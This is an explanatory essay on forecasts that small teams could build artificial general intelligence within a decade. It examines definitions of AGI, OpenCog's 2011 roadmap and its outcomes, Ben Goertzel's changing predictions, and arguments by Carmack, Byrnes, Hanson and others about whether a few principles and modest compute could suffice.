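# Forecasts that a small team could build artificial general intelligence within a decade, and the evidence critics ask for

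## What is being forecast, and what critics ask for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do the broad range of mental tasks people can, at about human level. The founders of AI research arguably had this goal in the 1950s, but most of their successors turned to narrower problems. Since the 2000s, some of the researchers who still pursued it have forecast that a team of between a few people and a few dozen, with modest funds, could build such a machine in about ten years. Ben Goertzel's OpenCog project published the best-known plan of this kind in 2011. Critics asked what measurable progress the forecast was based on.

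The question has been hard to settle, partly because people on both sides use the same words for different forecasts.

### What counts as AGI

Twelve researchers who wanted to build AGI, including Goertzel, wrote in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) that they were after systems with "the broad range of general intelligence found in humans". They contrasted this with narrow AI, meaning a system built for one task or one family of tasks. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but nobody could apply its skill to another problem without reprogramming much of it. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but to move it into insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to rewrite large parts of it and score new data by hand.

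Many current systems don't fit either label well. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a separate entry for general-purpose AI, which can perform a variety of tasks, and reserves "AGI" for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Generality comes in degrees, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes, uses five levels where earlier authors used two.

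Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on how AGI is defined. Suppose a system can prove theorems that defeat professional mathematicians but cannot run a household. By Thursday it has forgotten what it learned on Monday about a child's nut allergy. It also loses track of the shopping, and it cannot do the laundry because it has no hands.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten mental abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score, and deliberately leaves out motor skills. The system in the example would fall short because it forgets, but it would lose no marks for lacking hands. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, showed a similar gap when tested, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term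 memories. Its total score was 57%.

Other definitions give different answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reserves "AGI" for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complicated projects that take months. This definition also leaves out laundry, but it requires the ability of an expert rather than an educated adult, and a system that forgets by Thursday what happened on Monday would presumably struggle with such long projects. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR quotes, refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so whether physical work can be left out depends on how much of the economy "most" covers. Surveys of AI researchers often use a stricter target, high-level or human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That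 definition includes laundry, and the theorem-prover falls far short of it.

Each of these readings is defensible, but a forecast date for AGI, or a claim that it has arrived, is unclear unless it specifies which one it uses. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five families of definition to assess the claim that existing systems are already AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a ranking of capabilities, psychological test batteries or how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, on material from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are open to argument, but the same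 evidence can clearly lead to different answers depending on the definition.

Forecasts can also be ambiguous about what has to happen for them to come true. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the first existence of a capability, perhaps inside one company, from its wide use and from its effects on society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

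### Three statements that sound alike

Even with a definition in hand, "AGI is coming" can mean any of the following:

1. AGI is possible.
2. AGI will probably arrive by a certain date.
3. This team will build it by that date.

Each statement claims more than the one above it. If a team builds AGI by 2035, then AGI has arrived by 2035, and so it was possible, but the reverse inferences don't hold. The chance that one team succeeds by a date can't be larger than the chance that anyone does, and it may be much smaller. A forecaster who is optimistic about AGI can therefore still doubt that a particular small group will build it. For example, she might be certain that AGI is possible, put the odds of its arrival by 2035 at 50%, and think that if it does arrive by then, the group has a 2% chance of being the builder. That gives the group a 1% chance of building AGI by 2035.

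The three statements also need different evidence. The usual argument that AGI is possible is that the human brain, a physical object, already does what the machine is supposed to do, though *Pathways to AGI* (2026) mentions commentators who deny that anyone will ever reach AGI. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't establish when AGI will be built. Estimating a date requires knowing how fast the whole field is moving and how far it has to go. Evaluating a claim about one team requires knowing about its design, working code, people and money. Progress elsewhere may not improve that team's prospects, and may even count against them if it comes from an approach the team has rejected.

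Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) reports both a general forecast and a specific one from Goertzel. He expected human-level AGI in five to twenty years, and thought his own company could "fairly likely" get there in five to seven if it could raise reasonable funding. The general forecast covers 2025 to 2040, whoever builds the system. The forecast for his company runs only to 2027, but the funding condition makes it harder to score, because missing the date would not refute it if the company never raised the money. Because Goertzel believed that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were wasting resources on "intellectual dead ends", he could hardly cite their results as support for his own design.

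People who forecast when the field will reach AGI usually give a median, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that it will have arrived. Readers can easily mistake this for the year in which the forecaster expects AGI to arrive. Aguilera Briones reports that in one large survey of AI researchers, the median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047, but respondents also gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. Their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Someone who thinks AGI will probably never arrive has no median date.

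### What the critics want to see

Critics ask a forecaster to say what would count as success, show progress that others can measure, and show that this progress leads to the goal. These demands apply most strongly to a team that says it will build AGI itself, by a given date, with other people's money, and have little bearing on the mere claim that AGI is possible.

A usable definition of success has existed since 2005, when Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, argued that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people are paid to do. Adams and colleagues quote this as a pragmatic goal for their own work. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, would rather drop the term "AGI" and have forecasters name the specific milestone they mean, such as fully automated AI research. A milestone here is a result that an outsider can recognise when it happens.

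The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AGI is a milestone at all. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they ask why, if AGI is so momentous, its arrival should not be obvious to everyone, and they argue that a company's announcement of it would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on. This is a good objection to treating AGI's arrival as the day everything changes. But a team that promises to build AGI by a given date should still tell its funders what it means by the term, whether or not AGI would visibly affect the economy.

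Sarma and colleagues observe that prediction platforms, where people bet or compete on forecasts, have to write conditions that someone can check. Such conditions tend to describe a smaller achievement than most people mean by AGI, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier.

A definition of success can be used to judge a ten-year plan at its end, but judging it in the third year requires a measure of progress. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a more elaborate version, in which evaluators test an AI system and a sample of people on ten mental faculties and then produce a profile comparing the system's scores with the human ones. A system above the human median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each. The value of these tests depends on their construct validity,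 which is whether they measure the abilities they are supposed to measure. For example, a high score on a reasoning test is poor evidence of reasoning if the questions were in the system's training data.

Researchers trying to build AGI have also had doubts about how to measure it. Adams and colleagues thought human intelligence was too varied for a comprehensive, fine-grained scale, so they settled for a broad goal with milestones arranged by the stages of child development. They still wanted teams to specify their tasks and test environments, and warned that otherwise a team could give a convincing demonstration that other researchers cannot reproduce or compare with anything else. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues note that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

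The remaining issue is the link between progress and the goal, since a team can show real results without being close to general intelligence. Chess had a clear criterion of success, winning games, and Deep Blue met it. That did not make Deep Blue a partly finished general intelligence, because what its engineers had built did not carry over to other problems. Critics use the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating an early success as proof that one is on a continuous path to the goal.

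Researchers sympathetic to AGI knew this difficulty well. John Laird and Robert Wray, whom Adams and colleagues quote, warned that there is no guarantee a design that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence can be extended to meet the rest while keeping what it already does. The twelve authors took up the problem of finding suitable tests and left the problem of extending designs to individual research teams. That seems a fair division of labour, but a team with a ten-year forecast has to supply its own answer because the common roadmap doesn't provide one.

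Forecasters have offered several kinds of evidence in reply. Some argue from a design, explaining why its parts should work together and why no major discovery is still needed. Some cite expert opinion, from surveys or prediction markets. Others point to test scores or to trends, above all the trend in compute, the amount of computation used to train or run an AI system. Sarma and colleagues estimate that compute for leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. And some rely on demonstrations, in which a system does something observers had thought it couldn't do. Design arguments and demonstrations can favour a particular team. Surveys and trends nearly always concern the field as a whole, so they are much better evidence of when artificial general intelligence will be built than of who will build it. Even the evidence for dates varies in strength. Sarma and colleagues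 rate the compute trend as a highly robust signal and specific predicted years as a weak one.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The argument about small teams began when the most impressive AI systems were narrow. The strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now work across many fields, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and write most of the code at the leading laboratories. They have also helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. People still disagree about whether any of this is AGI. *Pathways to AGI* cites a suggestion by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, but through large models, large companies and enormous amounts of compute rather than by the route the small teams proposed.

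## OpenCog's ten-year plan and the demand for evidence

OpenCog's plan is unusually well documented for a small-team forecast. Ben Goertzel and his colleagues published a design, a budget and a schedule. Outsiders challenged them on it in 2011, and every date on the schedule has now passed.

### The design

Goertzel's company Novamente and the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence started OpenCog in 2008 as an open-source project, using code Novamente had already written. Its purpose was to implement CogPrime, a cognitive architecture Goertzel had been refining since about 1996. A cognitive architecture is a design that combines components such as memory, reasoning and learning into one mind-like system.

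*AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal* (2013), which he wrote for Jeffrey Epstein's foundation, briefly describes how CogPrime should work. CogPrime has separate kinds of memory for facts, skills, sensations, past episodes, goals and the allocation of attention, each with its own learning processes. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) reasons about facts that may be uncertain. MOSES learns skills by repeatedly varying small programs and keeping the variants that do better. Economic Attention Networks (ECAN) allocates processing time. All these processes read from and write to one knowledge store, the Atomspace, a network of weighted, labelled links.

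The shared store is meant to let the processes help each other, which Goertzel calls cognitive synergy. Suppose a robot in a preschool is trying to learn to build a tower, and MOSES is making no progress because almost every program it tries knocks the blocks over. The system could turn some of its records into statements of fact, such as that wide blocks hold up narrow ones, and PLN could reason from these to a better plan. Goertzel saw this cooperation as the core of the design, and expected it to produce intelligence that the same components would not show if they ran without sharing information.

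### What Goertzel said it would cost

In *what would it take to move rapidly* (2010), an October blog post, Goertzel estimated the cost of building an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character with roughly the mind of a small child, which his team would then teach and study. He wanted about ten AI programmers, five people each for infrastructure, robotics and the virtual world, and a few support staff. With himself, his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin and a business manager, that made 33. At $130,000 each, they would cost $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office. He thought the toddler would most likely take five years, though he allowed for three to eight. That brought the total to $25 million, or as little as $10 million with more staff hired outside the United States.

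Goertzel's $25 million figure covered only the development of an AI with toddler-level intelligence. He gave no figure for reaching adult-level intelligence from there, although he told a commenter that it might not take much longer.

By December 2013 he was asking Epstein's foundation for $80 million and 80 staff over eight years. The first five years, at roughly $9 million a year, would produce a machine with the general intelligence of a three- to five-year-old, and the last three would take it to the adult level. The child-level stage would therefore cost about $45 million, up from $25 million in the estimate three years earlier. The estimate was clearly not stable, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the later project also covered genomics and theorem-proving.

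Goertzel argued that if all the parts of the design worked roughly as expected, the whole should reach human-level AGI, and that all the parts very likely would work. His 2013 proposal divides the work on integrated cognition into twelve areas, including planning, language and perception. If each had a 90% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve would succeed would be 0.9^12, or about 28%. This calculation is only an illustration, and the real chance could be higher, because successes may well go together and a team can replace a part that fails. But it also leaves out what is probably the larger uncertainty, whether twelve working parts would together produce human-level AGI.

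Goertzel estimated that his colleagues had implemented maybe 40% of CogPrime, and said they had chosen that part largely because it was useful in Novamente's commercial projects. Several research problems remained, each the size of a PhD thesis. He wrote that his 900-page book on the design offered a careful qualitative argument, not an irrefutable one. He had met a fair number of people who could have funded the project, and would have if they had been confident that it would work. He concluded that OpenCog probably needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration so striking that people would have to take the goal seriously, but that it would be hard to build one without the money.

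### The roadmap

Soon afterwards, OpenCog published its schedule, which ran from 2011 to 2023. It began with a character in a video game. By the end of 2012, the character was to have "toddler-level" intelligence, which meant answering simple questions in English about its surroundings, asking for clarification when it didn't understand an instruction, and learning through interaction.

Under the plan, the team would build a complete "proto-AGI mind" in 2013 and 2014 that could control humanoid robots, learn language from experience and share knowledge between agents. In 2015 and 2016 the team would take the robots out of the laboratory, have the system combine findings from research papers with findings from data, and make a first attempt at theorem-proving.

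The 2017–2018 stage was called "AGI Experts". Its most ambitious product was to be an artificial scientist that would run a small molecular biology laboratory on its own, designing the experiments, operating the equipment and describing the results in English. The team would also build a household robot and a virtual assistant. The next stage, "Full-On Human Level AGI", was planned for 2019 to 2021. The team would merge these specialists into a single mind and teach it enough programming to improve parts of its own code. More advanced self-improvement would follow until 2023.

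OpenCog cautioned that a project with many funders, each with its own goals, could not plan precisely so far ahead, and that some tasks would come earlier or later than scheduled. It also said the whole plan depended on the ideas behind CogPrime being at least approximately correct. If they turned out to be "profoundly incorrect or incomplete", the team might have to extend the timeline substantially.

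These caveats are sensible, but they mean that an outsider could not tell whether a missed date was due to a wrong design or, say, a late grant. OpenCog also did not name any result that would count against the design itself. The stage for human-level AGI is especially vague. The team would merge the specialists, assess the risks and teach the system computer science, but the plan includes no test that the merged system would have to pass.

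The near-term plan was much easier to check. OpenCog's *Roadmap*, a page on the project's wiki last edited in March 2011, gave exact dates for the first two years:

- **15 July 2011:** a video of a game character learning from a human player in a world of blocks, with a live demonstration that the team did not expect to be very robust
- **1 October 2011:** a public alpha release
- **1 March 2012:** a character that plays hide-and-seek, which requires it to model what other players know, and builds its own hiding places between rounds
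- **1 June 2012:** a sturdier version of the same
- **31 December 2012:** OpenCog 1.0

Anyone could have checked whether these milestones were met on time, but it would have been harder to say how much they proved. The wiki describes version 1.0 as a robust engine for creating virtual characters, while the long-range roadmap schedules toddler-level intelligence for the same period. The team could have released the engine on schedule without coming close to toddler-level intelligence.

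### The exchange on LessWrong

In 2011, users discussed the plan on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the future of AI. An OpenCog developer complained that people were misdescribing the roadmap, in which AGI was not a "few years" away. A critic replied by quoting the entry for 2019–2021, and added that the claim that one could develop AGI within a decade was very extraordinary and demanded extraordinary evidence. Another participant used his own forecast graph to put the chance at about 12%, and thought the claim ambitious but not all that extraordinary.

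A second OpenCog developer then tried to supply the evidence, and sensibly separated two questions: whether the design would produce AGI once the team had fully implemented and tested it, and whether the team could finish that work within a decade.

To support the design, he pointed to papers, conference talks and a summer school in which the team explained why various parts should work. The explanations mixed intuitive arguments, mathematics and empirical results. He granted that they were not a formal proof but thought they were good evidence. On the timing, he argued that the design needed no major conceptual breakthrough and could run on existing hardware. He said that nobody could realistically estimate the exact number of years, but that the work was unlikely to need more than about twenty, given adequate funding.

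The case for the design was the stronger of the two, but it was mostly evidence about components. According to Goertzel's 2013 proposal, MOSES had mined data for commercial clients and analysed genomes, OpenCog's language software had supported a teaching website and a US government information system, and students at Xiamen University had used OpenCog to control a small humanoid robot in 2009. These are respectable results for narrow AI, but CogPrime was a candidate for general intelligence because of the synergy between its components, which a genome analysis by MOSES does not test. The mathematics had the same limitation, since Goertzel described the book as a qualitative argument for the whole design together with formal treatments of some of its components.

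Three years later, the project's leaders, Goertzel and Yu (2014), made a similar assessment in *From here to AGI*, writing that complex architectures aimed at AGI were still "partially implemented and inadequately tested". They nevertheless projected that their own roadmap could take a decade or less. The online *CogPrime Overview* was more cautious. It said that nobody could know for sure how far the design would go, though human-level intelligence seemed plausible once the team had built, tuned and tested it.

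The case for the timing was weak. A developer who won't estimate how many years the work will take, and whose outer limit is twenty, has not defended a roadmap that reaches human-level AGI in ten. The team's record also gave grounds for doubt. Goertzel estimated that the work since 2001 had covered about 40% of the design. At that pace, the team would have finished the rest in about 2024, and the system would still have needed teaching. More staff might have made the work much faster, but the existing team's record isn't evidence that they would have.

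For *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, another LessWrong post, Alexander Kruel asked Goertzel where he would give $100,000, and Goertzel chose OpenCog. One critic replied in the comments that anyone who accepts a founder's evaluation of his own project as objective truth would have to fund other founders' projects too. Another wanted some sign that the team had new insights, since plenty of groups were doing research and development. A developer mentioned forthcoming books, the wiki and the 1.0 release due at the end of 2012. When asked what the new insights were, he said that "new" was relative and that he couldn't answer without knowing how familiar the questioner was with OpenCog. Someone offered a better defence, arguing that evolution produced intelligence without any insight, so hard work with machine learning tools might be enough.

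### What the project delivered

Goertzel's 2013 proposal is a useful progress report because he had to tell a funder what remained to be done. A year after version 1.0 was due, OpenCog had a planner for moving and building in a 3D game world, and fairly robust software for understanding language. Its method for choosing actions worked reasonably well but was still simplistic, and it could not carry out several procedures at once. PLN could handle reasoning about time but not yet about space, although the roadmap had scheduled reasoning about spatial scenes for 2011–2012.

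Almost three years into the roadmap, the team proposed new milestones that were close to the roadmap's beginning. In the first year it would aim for simple dialogue about objects, events and goals in the game world, and for building tasks with blocks. In the second year the character would learn to reason about other minds. The 2011 plans had scheduled very similar abilities for 2012.

OpenCog's developers did complete some of the later work. The 2011 roadmap called for research on a single rule engine to replace several separate ones, and OpenCog eventually had one. Developers also connected the software to humanoid robots, including Hanson Robotics' Sophia, and built a chatbot that could take in visual information and control a robot's movements. But the project's own accounts contain no record of an artificial scientist running a laboratory or a robot doing housework.

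The team had planned to reach human-level AGI by 2021, but that year it stopped maintaining the main code repository. OpenCog now labels the repository obsolete, warns that some of the code won't compile, and describes the contents as a laboratory for combining AI methods that is "very far from" AGI. Developers had moved the most active parts elsewhere, so this repository alone is not a fair measure of the project. In a fuller inventory from 2024, OpenCog lists the Atomspace, the shared knowledge store, as active and supported. It lists PLN, the attention system, the unified rule engine, the original MOSES and the robot software as abandoned, which leaves the Atomspace without most of the processes that were supposed to cooperate through it.

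### Was money the problem?

Goertzel says AGI has not arrived in the time he forecast because hardly anyone tried to build it. According to Mind Matters, in 2020 he also blamed a lack of funding, his rivals' dead ends, and computing infrastructure poorly suited to AGI. In the 2026 debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Liron Shapira reminded him of a 2007 talk in which he had said AGI could arrive in ten years. Goertzel replied that the talk's title had ended with "If We Really, Really Try", and that the people who controlled the resources had not been willing to try until ChatGPT appeared.

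This is a fair defence of the 2010 estimate, because nobody can find out whether $25 million would produce a toddler-level AI unless someone provides the money. It is a weaker defence of the roadmap, because OpenCog had already allowed for its staff shortage when it set those dates, and wrote that extra funding might bring some of them forward. It expected to reach most of the two-year plan's milestones with the money it had. The exceptions, mainly in vision and language, depended on a fundraising drive.

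Goertzel had a larger team before. Webmind, his company of the late 1990s, had 45 people researching AGI at its height, compared with the 33 he asked for in 2010, but it did not produce a toddler-level AI. Computers were slower then and the design was less mature, and Goertzel says the work taught him a good deal about what not to do. Still, Webmind's experience counts somewhat against the idea that staff were the only thing missing.

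A funder could test the funding explanation by paying for the project and comparing the results with its milestones. The 2013 proposal would have allowed this comparison, because it required the system to pass a three-year-old's version of an intelligence test in its third year and an adult version in its seventh. A cheaper test would be to run the whole system on a task where the components are supposed to help each other, then repeat the task with one component switched off at a time. If synergy is real, the whole system should do clearly better than the reduced versions. A disappointing result would be inconclusive, because Goertzel and Wigmore argue that an unfinished system may show little benefit from synergy. But a good result would have been more useful to a sceptical funder than another volume of theory, and a small team could have afforded the experiment.

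Goertzel's claim about his rivals needs a different test, which is whether systems built around large language models stop improving at the abilities he says they lack. He told Shapira that these include long-term memory, creativity, grounding ideas in reality and continual learning (learning new things without losing old ones). GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which supports his claim for 2025 models.

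Other evidence has gone against Goertzel. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a post from spring 2026, he wrote that returns to scale had flattened over the last two generations of models, but gave no data. That September, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a report from the AGI Society, which he leads, gave the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Whatever the test's merits, these scores would be surprising if such models were a dead end.

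The AGI Society's report responded to executives who had said that AGI was here, objecting that they had not specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. This is a good objection, and much the same one applies to the last stage of OpenCog's roadmap.

Goertzel can reply that the leading systems are no longer pure language models, since companies now add memory stores, code interpreters and proof checkers to them. This is true, and the additions bring the systems a little closer to his idea of many cooperating parts. But they also make his claim harder to refute, because he could credit any success to them. He would do better to name in advance an ability that such systems will still lack on a given date. Even if that prediction came true, it would not show that his own design works.

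### Hyperon and the forecasts of 2026

That design is now OpenCog Hyperon, a new version of the system. SingularityNET, an organisation Goertzel founded in 2017, develops it. The design paper, *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), presents it as broad and complex enough to reach human-level AGI and beyond, and rejects architectures centred on language models as too simple. Hyperon keeps the Atomspace, PLN and ECAN, and adds a programming language called MeTTa, in which different kinds of knowledge are supposed to work together. Much of what OpenCog listed as abandoned in 2024 was therefore old code for ideas that Goertzel still holds.

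The project nevertheless uses language models. Goertzel's team has built OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with Hyperon's long-term memory and symbolic reasoning. If OmegaClaw does something impressive, outsiders will want to know how much the language model contributed. Running the agent without the Hyperon parts would show this.

Published benchmark results for Hyperon as a whole are hard to find. Goertzel's spring post lists its components and reports a series of breakthroughs with OmegaClaw, but includes no test scores. He describes the infrastructure as early but scalable, and says his colleagues are still building the full cognitive architecture on top of it. In the same post, he writes that human-level AGI could emerge in twelve to eighteen months.

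His forecasts have changed as follows:

| Made in | Forecast | Implied date | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (Goertzel) | AGI toddler in about 5 years | 5 years after funding | $25 million |
| 2011 (OpenCog) | Human-level AGI | 2019–2021 | Design roughly correct |
| 2013 (Goertzel) | Human-level AGI in 8 years | About 2022 | $80 million |
| 2014 (Goertzel and Yu) | Roadmap complete in a decade or less | By 2024 | None given in the abstract |
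| 2020 (Mind Matters) | His company reaches AGI in 5–7 years | 2025–2027 | Reasonable funding |
| Spring 2026 (Goertzel) | AGI in 12–18 months, or easily 36–48 | 2027–2030 | None |
| 2026 (Shapira) | AGI around 2029 | 2027–2032 | None |

In January 2026, Goertzel (2026) made another forecast in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, giving 2027–28 as his best guess for AGI and calling a breakthrough in 2026 possible but not probable.

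Goertzel's forecast of the wait for AGI shortened from eight to ten years in 2011 to one or two in January 2026, though the predicted date slipped by about seven years over that time. The early forecasts were about what his own team would build, whereas the January guess is about when anyone will build AGI. He mentions Yann LeCun's work on world models and many less public projects alongside Hyperon. If a large company builds AGI in 2028, Goertzel will have been right about the date, but that won't support the claim that a small team could do it.

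Goertzel has not given up that claim. When Shapira asked whether he would speed up AI research everywhere if he could, Goertzel said yes, because he thought he could still reach AGI before the big technology companies and the Chinese government.

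## Could a small team be enough?

Goertzel is not alone in thinking that a small team could build AGI. Peter Voss, who coined the term "artificial general intelligence" with him and Shane Legg in 2002, has argued for a version of the claim. So have John Carmack, the programmer behind the games *Doom* and *Quake*, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain. The argument needs four premises:

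1. General intelligence rests on a few principles.
2. The principles fit in a modest amount of code and run on affordable hardware.
3. A small group can find them in about ten years.
4. Larger rivals will not get there first by another route.

Hardly anyone defends all four. Carmack thinks the code will be short but doesn't expect to be first. Byrnes expects a small group to succeed but doesn't say which one, and he hopes it won't happen soon.

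### A few principles or a great deal of knowledge

The main evidence that a few principles could be enough is the human brain. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets with this one brain design, without modification.

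The economist Robin Hanson has long taken nearly the opposite view. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, a book-length debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that a mind's power comes mostly from a huge stock of knowledge and specialised skills, built up through many separate innovations, and much less from a few insights about its design. If he is right, a small team with a brilliant design would still have most of the work ahead of it.

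The history of farming gives Hanson some support. People with modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years before any of them farmed, so the brain's design alone was not enough for farming, and they presumably also needed knowledge built up over generations. But Byrnes can point to the children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language without ever having been exposed to a grammatical language.

Douglas Lenat, who spent four decades trying to give a computer common sense, thought people would have to write the knowledge in by hand. Lenat (1995) gave examples such as that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. He argued that authors don't publish such facts because readers would find them confusing or insulting. Large language models have since learned a great deal of common sense from text, so Lenat was too pessimistic about what a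 machine could learn by reading, but the models' success supports the broader view that knowledge matters. Byrnes himself attributes their power almost entirely to imitating what people have written, and expects AGI to come from a different kind of system that works things out for itself.

Both sides may be partly right. A learning system could be based on a few principles and still need an enormous amount of experience to become useful. That would make the programming easier for a small team, but training would still be expensive.

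### Short code and cheap hardware

In a 2023 interview with Dallas Innovates, *Exclusive Q&A*, Carmack said that the source code for AGI would be a few tens of thousands of lines, which one person could write. A web browser such as Chrome has 20 to 30 million lines. He pointed out that a person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and estimated that about 40 megabytes of it describes the brain.

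That figure supports his estimate less than it seems to. At 40 characters a line, 40 megabytes is a million lines of code, so to get down to 25,000 lines he has to assume that more than 97% of it is redundant or irrelevant. This may be true, since he says the genome is not tightly coded. Existing AI systems are better evidence for him. The core logic of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, takes only thousands of lines, though it runs on top of a lot of other software.

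GPT-3 also shows that short code can be expensive to run. Carmack describes such models as a simple program "exploited at massive scale", and a small team can afford to write the program but not necessarily to run it at that scale. He compared the brain's perhaps 100 trillion connections with the roughly 160 billion adjustable numbers in a model like GPT-3, and concluded that computers might still fall short by a factor of 500 or more. He thought this estimate was far too pessimistic because brains are slow and sloppy, and he expected good enough hardware to be commonly available within a decade.

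Byrnes's guess is much lower. He thinks one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI and train it from scratch, using less than a thousandth of the computation that went into the leading language models of 2022. He puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. Ten data-centre chips could do this in about two months for less than $30,000, if each chip rents for $2 an hour, and almost any research group could pay that. But the estimate depends on Byrnes's opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he says that nobody knows how the cortex works.

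Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, take ChatGPT's success as a sign that hardware may no longer be a major bottleneck. But OpenAI trained and ran ChatGPT in Microsoft's data centres, so its success suggests at most that hardware isn't a bottleneck for OpenAI.

The best-known argument on the other side is in Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), reviewed 70 years of work on chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers kept building their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, and those programs kept losing to general methods that could use more computation. This history counts against Lenat's approach. It is mixed evidence on whether a small team could be enough, because the winning methods were general and often fairly simple but needed a lot of computing power to win.

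A team with too little computing power can also fail to recognise a good idea. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In training runs of about 10^15 operations, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design it replaced, and at 10^17 operations it was 28 times as efficient. However, a modern gaming card can do 10^17 operations in about 17 minutes, so a hobbyist could have noticed this advantage.

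Other improvements are harder to detect in small experiments. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text used to train it. According to Forethought, the new balance gives a tenfold or greater gain in the largest training runs but makes almost no difference at 10^20 operations, which would already take the gaming card about twelve days. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations have small or even negative benefits at small scales. A small team could therefore drop an idea that would have worked at a larger scale because it showed no benefit in their tests.

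### Finding the principles in ten years

Even if the finished program is short and needs little computing power, finding it can take a very long time. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, makes this point in a comment on Byrnes's essay. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but the field needed many years of research to develop it.

In 2023, Carmack thought AGI was about half a dozen insights away. He put the chance of clear "signs of life", meaning a computer-based being that most people recognise as intelligent and conscious, at 60% by 2030 and 95% by 2050. But those forecasts are for the whole field. He told his investors only that there was a "non-negligible chance" he would personally work out some of the important things. He said it would be "incredibly hubristic" to be confident of reaching AGI before OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese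 laboratories, and that his bet probably wouldn't succeed.

He still thought it was a good bet. If a team has a 2% chance of building something worth $1 trillion, the expected value is $20 billion, a thousand times the $20 million his investors put in. The 2% is little more than a guess, and the inventors might capture only a small part of the value. But by this arithmetic, a funder can sensibly back a small team while expecting it to fail.

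Byrnes thinks that once the new approach is clearly relevant to AGI, it might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. A team of six could do 30 person-years of work in five years. But he says that getting the approach to that point takes a lot of work. Researchers have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand how the cortex learns. He estimates that someone will succeed in "probably 5 to 25 years", but adds that nobody really knows.

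Voss and Jovanović argue that the search has barely begun. They estimate that very few of the tens of thousands of AI researchers work directly on AGI, and say that even those few drift towards whatever produces quick results. In their view, no project has yet had both the right theory and enough money. This explanation, like Goertzel's for OpenCog's missed dates, would fit almost any failure, and it doesn't help a funder work out which of the new theories is right. Voss has his own candidate, which his company Aigo.ai is developing.

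### Larger rivals

A small team also needs its larger rivals to fail, or at least to be slow. Carmack hopes "groupthink" will hold them back. He noticed that OpenAI, Google and Facebook had released image generators within months of one another, which he attributes to their hiring from the same pool of researchers. Since nobody knows how to build AGI, he thinks it's useful for some people to explore other approaches, including ideas from the 1970s to 1990s that failed on the computers of the time.

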